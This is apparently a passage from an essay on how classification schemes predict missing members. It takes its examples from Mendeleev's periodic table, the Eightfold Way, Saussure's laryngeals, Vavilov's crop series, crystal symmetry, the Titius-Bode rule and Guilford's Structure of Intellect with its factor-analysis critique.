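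Mendeleev suggested that argon was a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. Others were prepared to give up the table. The solution, which Ramsay proposed to Mendeleev in 1900, was a new column between the chlorine and potassium groups for elements that form no compounds. Ramsay had already used the idea in 1897 to predict an undiscovered element. If helium (atomic weight 4) and argon (40) belonged to one family, there should be another member with a weight of about 20, between fluorine and sodium. He and Morris Travers found that element, neon, a year later.

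The table could therefore lead chemists to a missing member of a known family, but not to an unknown family. Mendeleev based its groups on the oxides of known elements, so an element that forms no oxide had no group. Stewart suggests that Mendeleev might have noticed room for the noble gases if he had drawn the table as a spiral, since the atomic weights jump between each halogen (fluorine, chlorine and their relatives) and the metal after it. This seems too generous, because the jump from chlorine to potassium is 3.5 units, the same as the jump from sulphur to chlorine, where nothing is missing.

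### How Moseley made the number of gaps definite

Atomic weight was a poor guide to how many elements were missing, because the steps between neighbours are irregular. The French chemist Adolphe Wurtz pointed out in 1881 that cobalt and nickel have almost the same weight. He argued that Mendeleev's table would never have led chemists to cobalt if they had not already known about it. Ordering by weight would also misplace argon, which at 39.9 is slightly heavier than potassium but should come before it. Mendeleev's 1904 table gives argon's weight as 38.

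The English physicist Henry Moseley found a better ordering variable in 1913. Elements give off X-rays of characteristic frequencies when electrons strike them, and Moseley discovered that the frequency of the strongest line follows a simple rule:

√frequency = constant × (N − 1)

N is the atomic number, a whole number that goes up by one from each element to the next. Physicists later identified it as the number of protons in the nucleus. Iron is 26, cobalt 27 and nickel 28. If cobalt were unknown, chemists could tell that exactly one element was missing between iron and nickel because their X-rays would be two steps apart. Atomic number also places argon (18) before potassium (19) and tellurium (52) before iodine (53), regardless of their atomic weights. As Scerri and Worrall explain, an element's atomic weight depends on the mixture of its isotopes (heavier and lighter versions of the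 element) that happens to occur on Earth.

Chemists could now count the missing elements. Seven atomic numbers below uranium (92) had no confirmed element: 43, 61, 72, 75, 85, 87 and 91. By 1945 researchers had found all seven. The number of possible lanthanides was also now limited, because there are exactly 16 whole numbers between barium (56) and tantalum (73). Atomic number also ruled out elements more firmly than weight did, since no element could exist between cobalt (27) and nickel (28).

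Chemists still needed the table's columns to predict the chemistry of the missing elements, because they could not get it from atomic number. In the 1920s Friedrich Paneth reasoned that element 72 belonged below zirconium and would occur in zirconium ores, and researchers found the element, hafnium, there in 1923.

### What persuaded chemists?

Philosophers who think that predictions count for more than accommodations often point to Mendeleev. Peter Lipton wrote that "sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions", because the Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, after the discovery of gallium and scandium, two elements he had predicted. Scerri and Worrall found that the medal citation praises the regularities among known elements and mentions no new ones. Mendeleev also shared the medal with Meyer, who had not predicted any new elements.

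The historian Stephen Brush had searched the chemical literature and concluded that predictions did carry extra weight. Scerri and Worrall read his figures differently. Of 197 journal articles from 1871 to 1890 that mention the periodic law, 132 do not mention its successful predictions, and 33 of the 76 textbooks that present the law also leave them out. These omissions are only weak evidence against Brush's conclusion, because a chemist who uses a law need not explain why anybody accepted it. Argon is stronger evidence, because chemists seem to have treated finding a place for it as a major success even though nobody had predicted it. The new column was more than a repair, since its members had to fit between the right neighbours in row after row, and it led to the discovery of neon.

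Schindler (2014), in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, accepts the point about the medal and thinks the citation counts prove little. He bases his defence of prediction on Mendeleev's corrections to accepted measurements. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, who discovered gallium without using the table, first measured its density as 4.7, while Mendeleev had predicted about 6. De Boisbaudran then realised that sodium had contaminated his sample, and he measured the density again as 5.9. Schindler counts such corrections as predictions because nobody knew beforehand how they would turn out. He argues that they showed chemists that the table really was coherent, in that it arranged every element by a single quantity.

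Scerri and Worrall agree that Mendeleev's corrections mattered as much as the new elements. They disagree with Schindler about whether it matters that the results came afterwards. Their explanation of why the corrections were good evidence seems sufficient: independent measurements confirmed the new values, and Mendeleev had not used those measurements to build the table. Scerri has since denied that their paper simply favours either prediction or accommodation.

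Akeroyd (2010), in *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev’s successful predictions*, presents evidence that de Boisbaudran and Per Cleve, the chemist who recognised scandium as Mendeleev's eka-boron, had each used an older rule about triads to predict that these elements might exist. A triad is a set of three similar elements in which the middle one has roughly the average weight of the other two. For example, the weights of chlorine (35.5) and iodine (127) average about 81, and bromine's weight is 80. If the triads already implied that gallium and scandium might exist, their discovery was not independent support for Mendeleev's system. This objection does not account for the corrected weights of beryllium and uranium.

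Scholars disagree about whether Mendeleev got his predictions from the table. The philosopher Andrea Woody argued in 2014 that its format rules this out, because a table shows only order, not distances, and can support rough estimates at best. *How Mendeleev issued his predictions*, a reply to Woody, maintains that he did rely on it, for both physical and chemical properties. In *The Value of Completeness*, Pulkkinen emphasizes the row of oxide formulas that Mendeleev added to the table, which guided his predictions. The eka-silicon calculation supports the reply. The numbers came from measurements of known elements, as Woody's argument would suggest, but Mendeleev used the table to choose which elements to average.

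### Elements beyond the reach of the pattern

The table is less useful for predicting superheavy elements, which have more than about 100 protons. Researchers make them a few atoms at a time, and many last only a fraction of a second. In *Prediction and discovery in the search for chemical elements*, Seifert argues that the table no longer guides the search for new elements. Its seven rows are full now that every element up to number 118 has been discovered, and researchers instead rely on the nuclear shell model, a theory in which nuclei are especially stable when they contain certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82. The table can't predict which nuclei will be stable, because it puts all the isotopes of an element in the same place, even though some may last much longer than others.

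The columns may also be a less reliable guide to chemistry among the heaviest elements. Flerovium, element 114, sits below lead, but some experiments suggest that it is closer to the noble gas radon in how easily it evaporates and how little it reacts, and closer to mercury in other ways. Seifert cautions that these results rest on very few atoms. Stewart worries that chemists who assign superheavy elements to groups by habit may be repeating Mendeleev's mistake with the lanthanides. The numbering has a place for element 119 and every whole number after it, but it does not show where nuclei become too unstable to exist. Guesses at the last possible element have ranged from 137 to 190.

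## Particles, lost sounds, crops and crystals: schemes built on a rule

Nobody could count the gaps in Mendeleev's table until Moseley discovered atomic number. Other classifications started with a rule that fixed their places. Some of their empty places led to famous discoveries, but one such scheme had no place for a class of materials that exists.

### The tenth particle

In the 1950s physicists kept discovering particles that lasted longer than expected. They explained this with a new property, strangeness, a whole number that stays the same in any process governed by the strong nuclear force. In 1961 Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman each proposed sorting particles into families using a mathematical symmetry called SU(3). Many of the families have eight members, and Rosner explains in *The Eightfold Way* that Gell-Mann named the scheme after the Eightfold Path of Buddhism.

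The mathematics allows families of only certain sizes, including 1, 8, 10 and 27, but not 7 or 9. Physicists knew of eight baryons (the proton, the neutron and six heavier relatives) that made a complete family. Among the lighter particles called mesons, they knew of only seven that seemed to belong together, so Gell-Mann predicted an eighth with no charge and no strangeness. Experimenters found this particle, the eta meson, within a year or so. Cheng notes in *On the prediction of the Omega minus baryon* that the discovery attracted little attention, partly because the eta did not decay as expected and took further work to identify.

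By the summer of 1962 physicists also knew nine baryons with a spin (built-in angular momentum) of 3/2. A family of nine is not allowed, but the particles fitted neatly into a family of ten. The masses below are modern values in MeV, a unit in which the proton's mass is 938.

| Particles | Charges | Strangeness | Mass | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | −1, 0, +1, +2 | 0 | 1,232 | |
| Sigma-star | −1, 0, +1 | −1 | 1,385 | 153 |
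| Xi-star | −1, 0 | −2 | 1,533 | 148 |
| Omega-minus (missing) | −1 | −3 | ? | ? |

Each row has one particle fewer than the row above, because the highest charge drops out. The missing particle should therefore have charge −1 and strangeness −3. *Symmetries in particle physics* (2024) adds that it should have spin 3/2, like the rest of its family. The masses rise in nearly equal steps, as a formula by Gell-Mann and Susumu Okubo implies for this family. Adding the average step of about 150 to the xi-star's mass gives 1,683. Gell-Mann, working from the measurements available in 1962, published a figure of 1,685.

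He also predicted how the particle would behave. The strong force could break it up only into particles whose strangeness adds up to −3, and the lightest such combination weighs about 1,810 MeV, more than the omega-minus. So it would have to decay through the much slower weak force, and would last long enough to leave a visible track. Gell-Mann listed three likely decays and suggested making the particle by firing mesons called kaons at protons. A team at Brookhaven National Laboratory, led by Nick Samios according to *An introduction to the quark model* (2012), did this and reported the omega-minus in 1964, with a mass of 1,686 MeV, give or take 12.

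The search was a test because other schemes led to different predictions. The nine baryons could also have belonged to a family of 27, but that family includes a particle with strangeness +1, which had not appeared in experiments that should have produced it. The Sakata model, which treated other particles as made of the proton, the neutron and the lambda baryon, used the same symmetry but had no place for the omega-minus. Gell-Mann had taken that model seriously enough to write up much of his own work in its terms.

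But a rule helps only when somebody applies it. *From Sakata Model to Goldberg-Ne'eman Quarks and Nambu QCD Phenomenology* argues that physicists should have predicted the xi-star in the same way, but they noticed the family of ten only after finding that particle. Sheldon Glashow and J. J. Sakurai then published the first prediction of the omega-minus. Sakurai later said he and Glashow were embarrassed by the paper because they had put numbers into the mass formula without noticing that it gave equal steps in mass.

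In 1964, Gell-Mann and George Zweig separately explained the pattern by proposing that baryons consist of three smaller particles, later called quarks. With three kinds of quark (up, down and strange), there are ten ways to choose three if repeats are allowed and order does not matter. Four of the combinations contain no strange quark, three contain one, two contain two, and one contains three. These four groups are the rows of the table, and the masses rise in steps from one row to the next because a strange quark is heavier than the others.

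### From a place in the mathematics to a particle

The philosopher Sorin Bangu argued in 2008 that the prediction had a missing premise. Nine positions in a mathematical pattern corresponded to particles, and the tenth was mathematically similar to them, but it does not follow that a tenth particle exists. Similarly, if a field of 500 square metres is five metres longer than it is wide, the equation for its width has two solutions, 20 metres and −25 metres, but a field cannot have a negative width.

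Bangu called the missing premise the reification principle. It holds that if one element of the mathematics refers to something physical, then a formally similar element does too. He found no scientific reason to believe it and compared it to numerology. *Avoiding Reification*, a reply to Bangu, argues that physicists did not need the principle, because mathematics can suggest a hypothesis without guaranteeing it. The philosopher Tricard objects that if empty places were harmless, physicists would have had no reason to reject the family of 27 when one of its members failed to appear.

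Cheng gives a more down-to-earth justification. The symmetry had already sorted several families successfully, including one that the eta completed. Also, in quantum mechanics, any process that no law forbids has some chance of happening, so an allowed particle should turn up if experimenters produce enough collisions. This seems right, and it supplies the additional premise Bangu asked for, that families under this symmetry come complete. The evidence for that premise comes from particles rather than from mathematics.

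The same reasoning is much weaker without such evidence. Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle an undiscovered partner. According to Cheng, theorists arrived at it mainly by looking for a way around a mathematical theorem rather than by finding a pattern in known particles. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva have found none of these partners.

### Sounds that no known language had kept

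Most European languages, along with Persian, Hindi and many others, descend from Proto-Indo-European. Nobody wrote it down, so linguists reconstruct it by comparing its descendants. In 1879 Ferdinand de Saussure, a 21-year-old Swiss student, proposed that it had contained sounds that had vanished from every descendant then known.

Saussure's evidence was the way vowels change within a root. Greek has *leipō*, "I leave", and *elipon*, "I left". The full root is *leip*, and the weak form, *lip*, has lost its *e*. He treats this as a general rule in the excerpts from his book in *A Reader in Nineteenth Century Historical Indo-European Linguistics*. A root contains an *e*, often followed by a sound such as *i*, *u*, *r* or *n*. When the *e* drops out, the second sound becomes the vowel.

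Some roots seemed to follow a different rule. *Proto-Indo-European Phonology* gives the example of *histāmi*, "I make stand", which has a long *ā*, and *statos*, "standing", which has a short *a*. Neither has an *e* to lose. Saussure proposed that the root had once contained an unknown sound, A, that behaved just like the *i* in *leip*:

- full form: steA, which became *stā*
- weak form: stA, which became *sta*

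In the full form, *e* and A merged into a long vowel, and in the weak form A served as the vowel. A second lost sound worked the same way in roots that alternate between long and short *o*, and in 1880 Hermann Møller added a third for roots with a long *ē*. The irregular roots now followed the same rule as the others. Saussure could say where in a word the lost sounds had stood and how they affected neighboring vowels, but not how people had pronounced them.

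Few linguists accepted the idea until they had a new language to test it on. Archaeologists had found clay tablets at the Hittite capital in what is now Turkey, and in 1917 Bedřich Hrozný published his evidence that Hittite was Indo-European. Hittite had a consonant, written ḫ, that matched nothing in the standard reconstruction. In 1927 the Polish linguist Jerzy Kuryłowicz showed that ḫ appears where Saussure's theory had placed A. *The Impact of Hittite and Tocharian* (2023) includes the example of Hittite *paḫš-*, "protect", and its Latin relative *pāscō*, "I pasture". Where Latin has a long *ā*, Hittite has an *a* followed by the lost consonant. Saussure could not have adjusted his theory to fit such words, because nobody could read Hittite in 1879.

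Hittite only partly confirmed the theory. Some words that begin with *a* in Greek or Latin have no ḫ in Hittite where the theory predicted one. Kuryłowicz explained these by adding a fourth sound, just like A except that it had disappeared from Hittite too. Others went further, and by 1960 one scholar had proposed eight lost sounds. Because linguists could always add another sound, the theory could explain almost any word. The lost sounds are usually called laryngeals, and *The Impact of Hittite and Tocharian* calls this period "laryngeal mania" and describes how linguists invented some of them just to complete symmetrical pairs.

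Linguists eventually returned to three sounds, and most had accepted the theory by the 1970s, about 90 years after Saussure proposed it. Both the three sounds and the extra ones filled empty places in a pattern, but the evidence for them differed. Whole groups of roots behaved as if the three sounds had existed, while the case for the extra sounds depended on a few awkward words or on the belief that a sound system should look symmetrical.

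### Vavilov's missing crops

Nikolai Vavilov, a Russian plant scientist, tried to do for crops what Mendeleev had done for the elements. He announced his law in 1920 and published it in English as *The law of homologous series in variation* (1922). He argued that closely related species vary in parallel. If wheat has varieties with and without awns (the bristles on the ear), then rye and barley should have both. A plant collector can list the varieties of one species and look for the missing counterparts in its relatives. Vavilov wrote, "New forms have to fill vacancies in a system" (reprinted in Bulatova, 2020, *Archives*). He compared the biologist to a chemist, who can work out a missing substance from its place in a series and then make it.

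Some of the vacancies were filled. Vavilov knew of bread wheat without a ligule, the small flap where a grass leaf meets the stem. In 1926 he found, on a Mediterranean island, durum wheat (the kind used for pasta) that also lacked one. The next year he found durum wheat without awns in Abyssinia, now Ethiopia. But in its account of these journeys, *Vavilov and his Institute* presents both as interesting finds rather than as predictions that had come true. *N. I. Vavilov’s Fundamental Research*, a 2026 review, credits his colleagues with confirming the law by finding missing forms in various countries.

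We can't calculate a success rate from this without a list of the forms that Vavilov and his colleagues named beforehand, including the ones they never found. Vavilov's station had also identified about 3,000 varieties of bread wheat alone, which left so many matching forms to look for in related crops that some were likely to turn up by chance.

Better evidence for the law came from genetics. Khlestkina (2025), in *Vavilov's law in the era of next-generation sequencing*, explains that related crops inherited many of the same genes, in much the same order, from a common ancestor. Wheat, rye and barley, for example, share genes that determine whether a plant needs a cold winter to flower. Mutations in the same gene can produce the same variation in each species. *Homoplasy in genome-wide analysis of rare amino acid replacements* reports a similar pattern in proteins, where closely related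 sequences are more likely to undergo the same change independently.

Shared genes do not explain every parallel. Short stems in cereals can result from a lack of gibberellin, a growth hormone. In rice and barley, some short varieties have a mutation that disables an enzyme needed to make the hormone. In wheat and rye, a mutation in a different gene increases an enzyme that uses up the hormone. The plants look alike and would appear side by side in Vavilov's series, but different genes make them short.

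Genetics also explains why some places stayed empty. Barley plants without a working copy of a gene called *Mlo* resist powdery mildew, a fungal disease. Breeders failed to produce the same mutation in bread wheat, which has three copies of the gene. A resistant plant must lose all three. If a treatment disables any given copy in one plant in 10,000, it will disable all three in about one plant in a trillion. In 2014 researchers disabled all three by gene editing, which made the wheat more resistant. The law was right that such a plant was possible, but it didn't predict that one would almost never arise naturally.

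### Why these predictions worked

Gell-Mann, Saussure and Vavilov all successfully used rules they could not explain. Gell-Mann regarded quarks as a mathematical fiction for several years, Saussure wrote his lost sounds as algebraic symbols, and Vavilov worked decades before anyone could read a gene. These cases support Duhem's claim that a classification can predict without a correct explanation. But in each case a common cause (quarks, the habits by which speakers built words from roots, or inherited genes) produced both the known members and the missing ones. A grid of butterfly colours and continents has no such common cause.

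The rules differed in how many outcomes they allowed. Gell-Mann's allowed only one particle in one place, and a mass of 1,500 MeV would have counted seriously against it. Saussure's was fairly strict as long as linguists kept to a few sounds. Vavilov's had so many places, and so many acceptable reasons for one to stay empty, that no single failure could count for much against it.

None of the rules could predict when the missing items would appear. Physicists found the omega-minus within two years because Brookhaven already had a suitable beam. Confirming Saussure's sounds took 48 years because archaeologists first had to dig up the tablets and Hrozný had to decipher them. Mildew-resistant wheat depended on the invention of gene editing.

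### The crystals that a complete list left out

Vavilov hoped that biologists might eventually describe his series geometrically, and he mentioned the classification of crystals, which was already complete, as a possible model. By 1891 Evgraf Fedorov in Russia and Arthur Schoenflies in Germany had each worked out that there are exactly 230 possible combinations of symmetries for a pattern that repeats regularly in three dimensions. Two decades later, X-rays showed that the atoms in crystals do form repeating patterns.

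The list also ruled things out. A repeating pattern can look the same after a half, a third, a quarter or a sixth of a turn, but never after a fifth. Floor tiles show the difficulty, since three regular pentagons around a point leave a gap of 36° and a fourth does not fit. The general proof is short. In a flat repeating pattern, we can reach equivalent points by taking whole numbers of steps in two fixed directions. A rotation that preserves the pattern moves these points onto one another, so the table of numbers (the matrix) that describes it contains only whole numbers. The two numbers on its diagonal add up to 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle of rotation. Therefore:

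2 cos θ = −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2

θ = 180°, 120°, 90°, 60° or 0°

A fifth of a turn is 72°, and 2 cos 72° is about 0.618, which is not a whole number. The same restriction applies in three dimensions.

The list showed which repeating patterns are possible, but not which ones suit the shapes of real molecules. About a third of known organic crystals belong to just one of the 230 groups, while some groups have very few examples.

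In April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman sent a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. He saw sharp spots in rings of ten, which pointed to fivefold symmetry (the number doubles because the pattern also looks the same after half a turn). Sharp spots meant the atoms were ordered over long distances. According to the textbooks, no crystal could produce that pattern.

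A respectable alternative explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at angles and can appear to have a forbidden symmetry. Shechtman looked for twins and found none, and he published the result with three colleagues in 1984. The chemist Linus Pauling kept defending twinning until he died ten years later. Most crystallographers changed their minds after 1987, when researchers grew samples large and perfect enough to study with X-rays.

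The proof about repeating patterns was correct, and it still is. The mistake was to assume that atoms in good order must form a repeating pattern. A string of two letters shows why they need not. Start with L, then keep replacing every L with LS and every S with L:

L → LS → LSL → LSLLS → LSLLSLSL

The rule fixes every letter, so the string is perfectly ordered. In a repeating string, the ratio of Ls to Ss would approach a fraction of whole numbers. Here it approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, which can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers, so the string never repeats. In the 1970s, Roger Penrose had found tiles that cover a floor in a similar way, with fivefold symmetry. Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt had been calculating what spots such a solid would produce, and their results matched Shechtman's pattern. They called these solids quasicrystals.

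Crystallographers could not have found the mistake by checking their list more carefully, because it was complete for the patterns it covered. Decades of X-ray work had given them good reason to think it covered every crystal. The Eightfold Way depended on a similar assumption. Its families include only particles made from three kinds of quark, and in 1974 physicists found a particle that contained a fourth, charm. Some theorists had expected charm, but for reasons unrelated to gaps in the families.

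The strictness of the crystal list was very useful because it excluded fivefold symmetry so clearly that Shechtman knew at once he had seen something important. A looser scheme could have classified his alloy as just another type. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal to a solid that produces an essentially sharp diffraction pattern, whether or not the arrangement of its atoms repeats.

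## Planets and human abilities: schemes whose empty places misled

A scheme can be right about an empty place by luck. Astronomers once had a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun that was right about two undiscovered bodies but badly wrong about the next one. In the twentieth century, the American psychologist J. P. Guilford spent three decades filling the gaps in a much larger scheme, a classification of human intellectual abilities, but his methods would have filled the gaps in almost any such scheme.

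### The rule that fitted until Neptune

The German astronomer Johann Titius published the planetary rule in 1766, and Johann Bode made it famous from 1772. The University of Oregon's *Bode-Titus Law* gives the recipe: write down 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, add 4 to each number, and divide by 10. The results are close to the planets' distances from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), where the Earth's distance is 1. For every planet after Mercury, the recipe amounts to a formula:

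distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^m

Here m is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. All six planets known in 1772 fitted fairly well, but nothing occupied the place where m is 3. Bode, quoted in *Titius–Bode law* (2011), refused to believe that "the Founder of the universe had left this space empty". Few people cared until 1781, when William Herschel discovered Uranus close to the next place after Saturn. Bode then urged astronomers to search the gap, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres there. Astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846.

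| Body | Calculation | Rule (AU) | Real distance (AU) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres | 0.4 + 0.3 × 8 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% |
| Uranus | 0.4 + 0.3 × 64 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 2% |
| Neptune | 0.4 + 0.3 × 128 | 38.8 | 30.06 | 29% |

The success with Ceres was less impressive than it looks. The planets' distances from the Sun grow by roughly similar ratios from one planet to the next. Without the rule, someone who expected a missing body between Mars (1.52 AU) and Jupiter (5.20 AU) could have divided the gap into two equal ratios and placed the body at √(1.52 × 5.20), or 2.81 AU. The rule gives almost exactly the same distance. The gap also contained no planet, since Ceres turned out to be one of a great many asteroids, which together weigh far less than the Moon.

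Uranus was a harder case, because it had a known neighbour on only one side. If the next planet could have been anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1 times as far out as Saturn, roughly the range of ratios between other neighbours, it had about one chance in ten of falling within 2% of the rule's figure, and coincidences with those odds are common.

The rule was also flexible enough to fit the planets Titius already knew, because he could choose the 0.4, the 0.3 and the doubling, and leave a gap. Mercury still needed special treatment. The number before 3 in a doubling sequence is 1.5, which would put Mercury at 0.55 AU instead of its actual 0.39, so the rule uses 0. Bryant (2011), in *Titius-Bode Law*, points out that the formula gives Mercury's place only if m is minus infinity, and that nobody knows a scientific reason for the pattern.

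Nobody knew why the planets' distances should follow the rule, so nobody could tell how far out it should hold. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each used Newton's theory of gravity to work out where to look for Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Both began by assuming a distance close to the one the rule gave. That distance was wrong, but their gravitational calculations still led them to the right part of the sky.

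Some defenders of the rule later noticed that Pluto, at 39.4 AU, is close to the distance the rule gives for Neptune. York University's *Bode's (Titius') Law (1772)* shows that putting Pluto in that place leaves Neptune without one, and that nothing known corresponds to the rule's place for Pluto at 77.2 AU.

A looser version of the rule may still be true. Krommydas and Scardigli (2025), in *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius–Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems*, report regular spacing in 32 systems with at least five planets each, including our own. They fitted each system separately, so their result does not support Titius's particular numbers. Some of the regularity could simply arise because planets on crowded orbits disturb one another. Computer-generated systems with randomly placed planets fit rules of this kind about as well as the solar system does, as long as the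 planets are not too close together.

### Guilford's cube of abilities

During the Second World War, Guilford directed research on tests for choosing American military pilots, and by 1945 he and his colleagues had identified about 25 mental abilities. Comrey (1993), in *Joy Paul Guilford*, recalls that Guilford never accepted the theory that a single general ability lies behind all of them. As the number of abilities grew, he wanted a system for classifying them, and in 1955 he presented the Structure of Intellect.

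The system describes each ability by three features. Guilford and Hoepfner (1966), in *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966*, define them as follows:

- The **operation** is what a person does with information. The five operations are cognition (recognising or understanding it), memory, divergent production (coming up with many answers), convergent production (finding the one right or best answer) and evaluation.
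- The **content** is the kind of information. It can be figural (such as shapes), symbolic (such as letters and numbers), semantic (meanings) or behavioural (other people's moods and intentions).
- The **product** is the form the information takes: units, classes, relations, systems, transformations or implications.

Crossing the three lists gives 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 cells, which Guilford drew as a cube. The divergent production of semantic units, for example, is the ability to think of many things that fit a description. One test for it asks people to list things that are white and edible. The symbolic version asks them to write words that contain a given letter. Cognition of behavioural units is the ability to read expressions, which people demonstrate by matching faces that express the same feeling.

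By June 1966 Guilford and Hoepfner had found abilities for 79 of the 120 cells. More than half of the 41 empty cells were in the behavioural part of the cube, where they had found abilities for cognition but not for memory, production or evaluation. They expected to use the cube to find the rest, and wrote that it had already "served to predict the existence of undiscovered factors". Comrey, who knew Guilford well, compared this use of the cube to chemists' use of the periodic table to find new elements.

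Comparing Guilford's categories to Mendeleev's table is generous, because Mendeleev based his estimates on the order of the elements and Guilford's categories have no order. Guilford could have swapped the figural and semantic columns without changing anything, so a filled cell gave no information about an empty one next to it. His empty cells did come with a description of the sort of test that should measure the missing ability, but not with a number that a later measurement could contradict.

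Nor was the number of cells fixed. According to Structural Learning's *Guilford's Theory of Intelligence*, Guilford later split figural content to make 150 cells and then split memory to make 180. Comrey explains that visual and auditory information had become separate contents, and recording a memory had become a separate operation from retaining it:

5 × 5 × 6 = 150

6 × 5 × 6 = 180

In the 1966 list, a few cells already contained one ability for sight and another for hearing, and the first split made that distinction official. This was reasonable, but each split also created 30 new places at once. If researchers found two abilities where the cube had room for one, Guilford could enlarge the cube. Chemists could not add places to the periodic table in this way because atomic numbers fixed them.

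### Writing tests for empty cells

Guilford's laboratory filled the cells by writing tests for them. For example, Dunham, Guilford and Hoepfner (1966), in *Abilities Pertaining to Classes and the Learning of Concepts*, studied the layer of the cube that concerns classes. Earlier studies had filled 12 of its 20 cells, and this study was the first to investigate two of the others, the convergent production of figural classes and of symbolic classes.

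The team wrote 16 new tests, partly by working out what each cell required and partly by adapting successful tests from similar cells. An existing test for semantic classes asked people to sort 12 common words into four groups. To fill the two empty cells, the team wrote one version with drawings and another with nonsense words. The study used 43 tests and three learning tasks, which took nine hours over three days. During an influenza epidemic at the school, only 177 students completed everything.

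Scores on the new tests could not by themselves show that a new ability exists. Some students will sort nonsense words better than others whether they use a special ability, a general one or a mixture. Guilford relied on factor analysis to separate these possibilities.

### What factor analysis leaves open

Factor analysis starts from correlations, which measure how closely the scores on two tests rise and fall together. A correlation of 0 means the scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. The analyst looks for a smaller set of underlying dimensions, called factors, that could produce all the correlations. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are connected. If the factors are independent, we can recover the correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products.

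The difficulty is that many different sets of loadings produce the same correlations. Suppose that a word test and a number test correlate at 0.27. A psychologist who believes in general intelligence can give both tests a loading of 0.6 on a general factor. A weaker second factor, with loadings of 0.3 and −0.3, distinguishes words from numbers. A psychologist who believes in separate abilities can instead give the word test 0.64 on a verbal factor and 0.21 on a numerical one, and give the number test the reverse. Both get the right answer:

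0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−0.3) = 0.27

0.64 × 0.21 + 0.21 × 0.64 = 0.27

We can picture each test as an arrow and the factors as axes on a graph. Turning the axes changes every loading but leaves the arrows, and the angles between them, where they were. Psychologists call this rotation. In matrix notation, if Λ is the table of loadings and T is a rotation, then TTᵀ is the identity matrix and

(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

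so the correlations stay the same. Testing more people doesn't help, because the ambiguity is in the mathematics.

An analyst therefore needs some other reason to prefer one rotation. One option is simple structure, in which each test has high loadings on only a few factors. This standard doesn't depend on what the analyst expects each test to measure, and it can distinguish real patterns from noise to some extent. In *The Uniqueness and Significance of Simple Structure*, Cattell and Gorsuch compared naturally structured data with largely random data. From different starting positions, they recovered much the same factors in the structured data, but the factors they recovered in the random data matched less closely.

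Dunham and colleagues instead started with a target, a table showing which factor each test should load on according to the cube. A computer then rotated the axes to bring the loadings as close as possible to the target. When some tests still did not fit, the team changed the target and rotated again, repeating this until they accepted the result. Psychologists call such methods Procrustean, after the bandit in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit his bed.

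The number of factors also came from the theory, as the team had the computer extract 16 because they had hypothesised 16, one of which was the student's sex. Before rotation, the results looked much more like general intelligence than a cube of separate abilities. Nearly all the tests correlated positively. The first factor accounted for 15.22 of the 44 units of variance (one for each test and one for sex), the second for only 1.95, and the other 15 combined for less than the first. Rotation spread this large first factor across the cells.

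A test could easily be made to appear to belong in a cell. The team treated a loading of 0.30 as significant, meaning that the factor accounts for 0.30², or 9%, of the variation in the test's scores. The 16 factors together accounted for a little over 60% of the variation in a typical test. If that were spread evenly, the test would have a loading of about 0.2 on every factor, so a modest turn of the axes could raise any one of them above 0.30. The axes can be turned through 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 independent angles. (The match with the cube's 120 cells is a coincidence.) The angles can't all be adjusted in every test's favour at once, but they leave a lot of freedom in fitting 43 tests.

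The team found an ability for each of the two new cells, though some individual tests failed. One test the team had written for figural classes did not load significantly on any factor. An older test, for recognising symbolic classes, loaded mainly on the new convergent ability, at 0.41 compared with 0.20 on the intended one. The team explained that picking the odd one out of a set involves forming two classes, one of which has a single member. That may be true, but they thought of it after seeing the result. They could treat a poor result as evidence against a test without doubting the cell it was meant for.

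### Did the abilities predict anything else?

The learning tasks were a fairer test, because the rotation did not use the students' scores on them. In each task, the students saw 96 examples and had to work out which of four concepts each one illustrated. In the figural task a drawing might contain a right angle, in the symbolic task a nonsense word might begin with a vowel, and in the semantic task a list of words might include something edible. If the cube was right, figural, symbolic and semantic abilities should each have mattered most in the task of the same name.

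The results only weakly supported this. The team divided each task into 12 stages. In the semantic task, the ability to recognise classes of meanings never reached a loading of 0.20, while the ability to recognise classes of symbols reached it at six stages. The semantic ability had a loading of 0.41 when students put the concepts into words at the end, but its loading was 0.40 when they described the concepts in the figural task, so it may simply have helped them describe things. Dunham and colleagues called the overall agreement between abilities and tasks positive but small. They suggested that students translate one kind of content into another as they learn. If people can do that freely, knowing a task's cell is of little use for predicting who will do well at it.

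### Random theories do as well

John Horn and J. R. Knapp tested Guilford's method in *On the subjective character of the empirical base of Guilford's structure-of-intellect model* (1973). Using data from his laboratory's own studies, they made up rival theories by assigning tests to factors at random, then used those assignments as the targets for rotation. The random theories received about as much support as Guilford's had, so that support was weak evidence for his theory.

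Guilford defended his approach to rotation in a reply the following year. He had a reasonable point, which his team had already made in 1966, that "blind" rotation, with no theory to guide it, can produce factors that nobody knows how to interpret. Every analyst has to choose a rotation somehow. But Horn and Knapp objected that his procedure gave the theory hardly any chance to fail, not that he had started with one. The title of their rejoinder, *Thirty Wrongs Do Not Make a Right*, sums up why a long series of successful studies could not support the cube. Passing 30 times is no evidence for a theory if a random theory would have passed each time.

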